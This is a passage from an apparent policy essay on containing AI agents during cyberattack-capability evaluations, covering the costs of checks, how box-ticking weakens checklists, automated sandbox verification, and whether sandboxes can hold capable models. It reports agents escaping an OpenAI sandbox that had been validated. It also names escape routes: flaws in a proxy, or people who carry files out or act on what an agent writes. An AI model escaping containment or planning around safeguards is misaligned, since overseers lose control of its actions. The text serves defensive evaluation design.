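break-ins on average. Suppose that a check costs $2,000 and would prevent nine in ten of them. It then prevents about 0.38 break-ins, and it pays for itself if the average break-in costs its victims more than about $5,200. One day of professional investigation could cost a company that much. In an environment with a rate 100 times lower, the break-in would have to cost about $520,000, so the case for the check would depend on the risk of rare but serious harm.

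The expensive items are strong virtual machines, skilled attackers and staff who can respond at night. Lu wants organisations and countries with limited resources to share evaluation environments instead of building their own. A small evaluator could also run its tasks inside a developer's environment, though it would lose some independence. Or it could use a closed network, which is easier to check than one with carefully filtered internet access. Some evaluators will be unable to do any of this. They can still test models without tools, but they should not run an agent that has no safeguards and is instructed to attack.

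### Do checklists create false confidence?

OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the agents got out, so it could truthfully have reported the sandbox as "validated". Kathy Hsu described a similar problem with federal networks in FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), observing that a completed assessment cannot establish whether today's defences and response procedures will work together.

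Boxes that people tick without doing the work make this worse. Take the earlier illustration in which 2% of supposedly offline environments are open and a negative test catches 95% of those. If every evaluator runs the test, a pass leaves a chance of about 1 in 1,000 that the environment is open. Now suppose that 30% of evaluators tick the box without running the test:

P(open | ticked) = 0.02 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05) ÷ [0.02 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05) + 0.98] ≈ 0.0068

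The chance is now about 1 in 147, more than six times as high. That is still lower than the 1 in 50 chance without a checklist, but a reader who believes the earlier, smaller figure may agree to remove too many of a model's safeguards.

Automation avoids most of this problem. In Northgate's test, a run cannot start until the sandbox has passed its checks, so nobody has to declare that it passed. Where a person must judge, the evaluator can attach the log, and an auditor can repeat a few randomly chosen checks. An entry for what remains unproven also helps, because an evaluator who leaves it blank is claiming to have proved everything.

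These measures cannot find a channel that nobody has thought of, and a completed page may lead people to stop looking for one. That risk will probably never disappear, but regular attacks by outsiders who have not seen the list would reduce it.

### Will any sandbox hold a sufficiently capable model?

The UN panel doubts that stopping this summer's incident shows people can keep control of more capable systems. In its press release, the panel asks whether safeguards designed today will still work once agents can understand and plan around them. If they will not, evidence about a sandbox may mean very little for the models that matter most.

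It is reasonable to doubt any boundary that works by resisting attack, since each new model may find flaws that earlier attackers missed. But if the boundary works by removing the connection to outside networks, the agent cannot get out through a flaw in a proxy, however clever it is. It would need another route, such as a person who carries files out or acts on what it writes. The evaluator can list and restrict those routes too, although nobody can verify people's behavior the way a program can verify firewall rules.

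As models improve, better isolation may therefore mean a less realistic test. This tradeoff also makes the drill and the notice to victims more valuable, since they limit harm after the boundary fails.

The objection also doesn't justify running a test without evidence that the environment will contain the particular model. Without that evidence, outsiders face more risk from the test, and the argument for protecting them is stronger. The evaluator can give the agent fewer tools, keep the model's safeguards on, move the test to a disconnected machine or postpone it. Postponing creates its own risk if the developer releases the model anyway, because the public then faces a model whose abilities nobody has measured. A rule about isolation would work best alongside one that delays release until someone can run the test safely.
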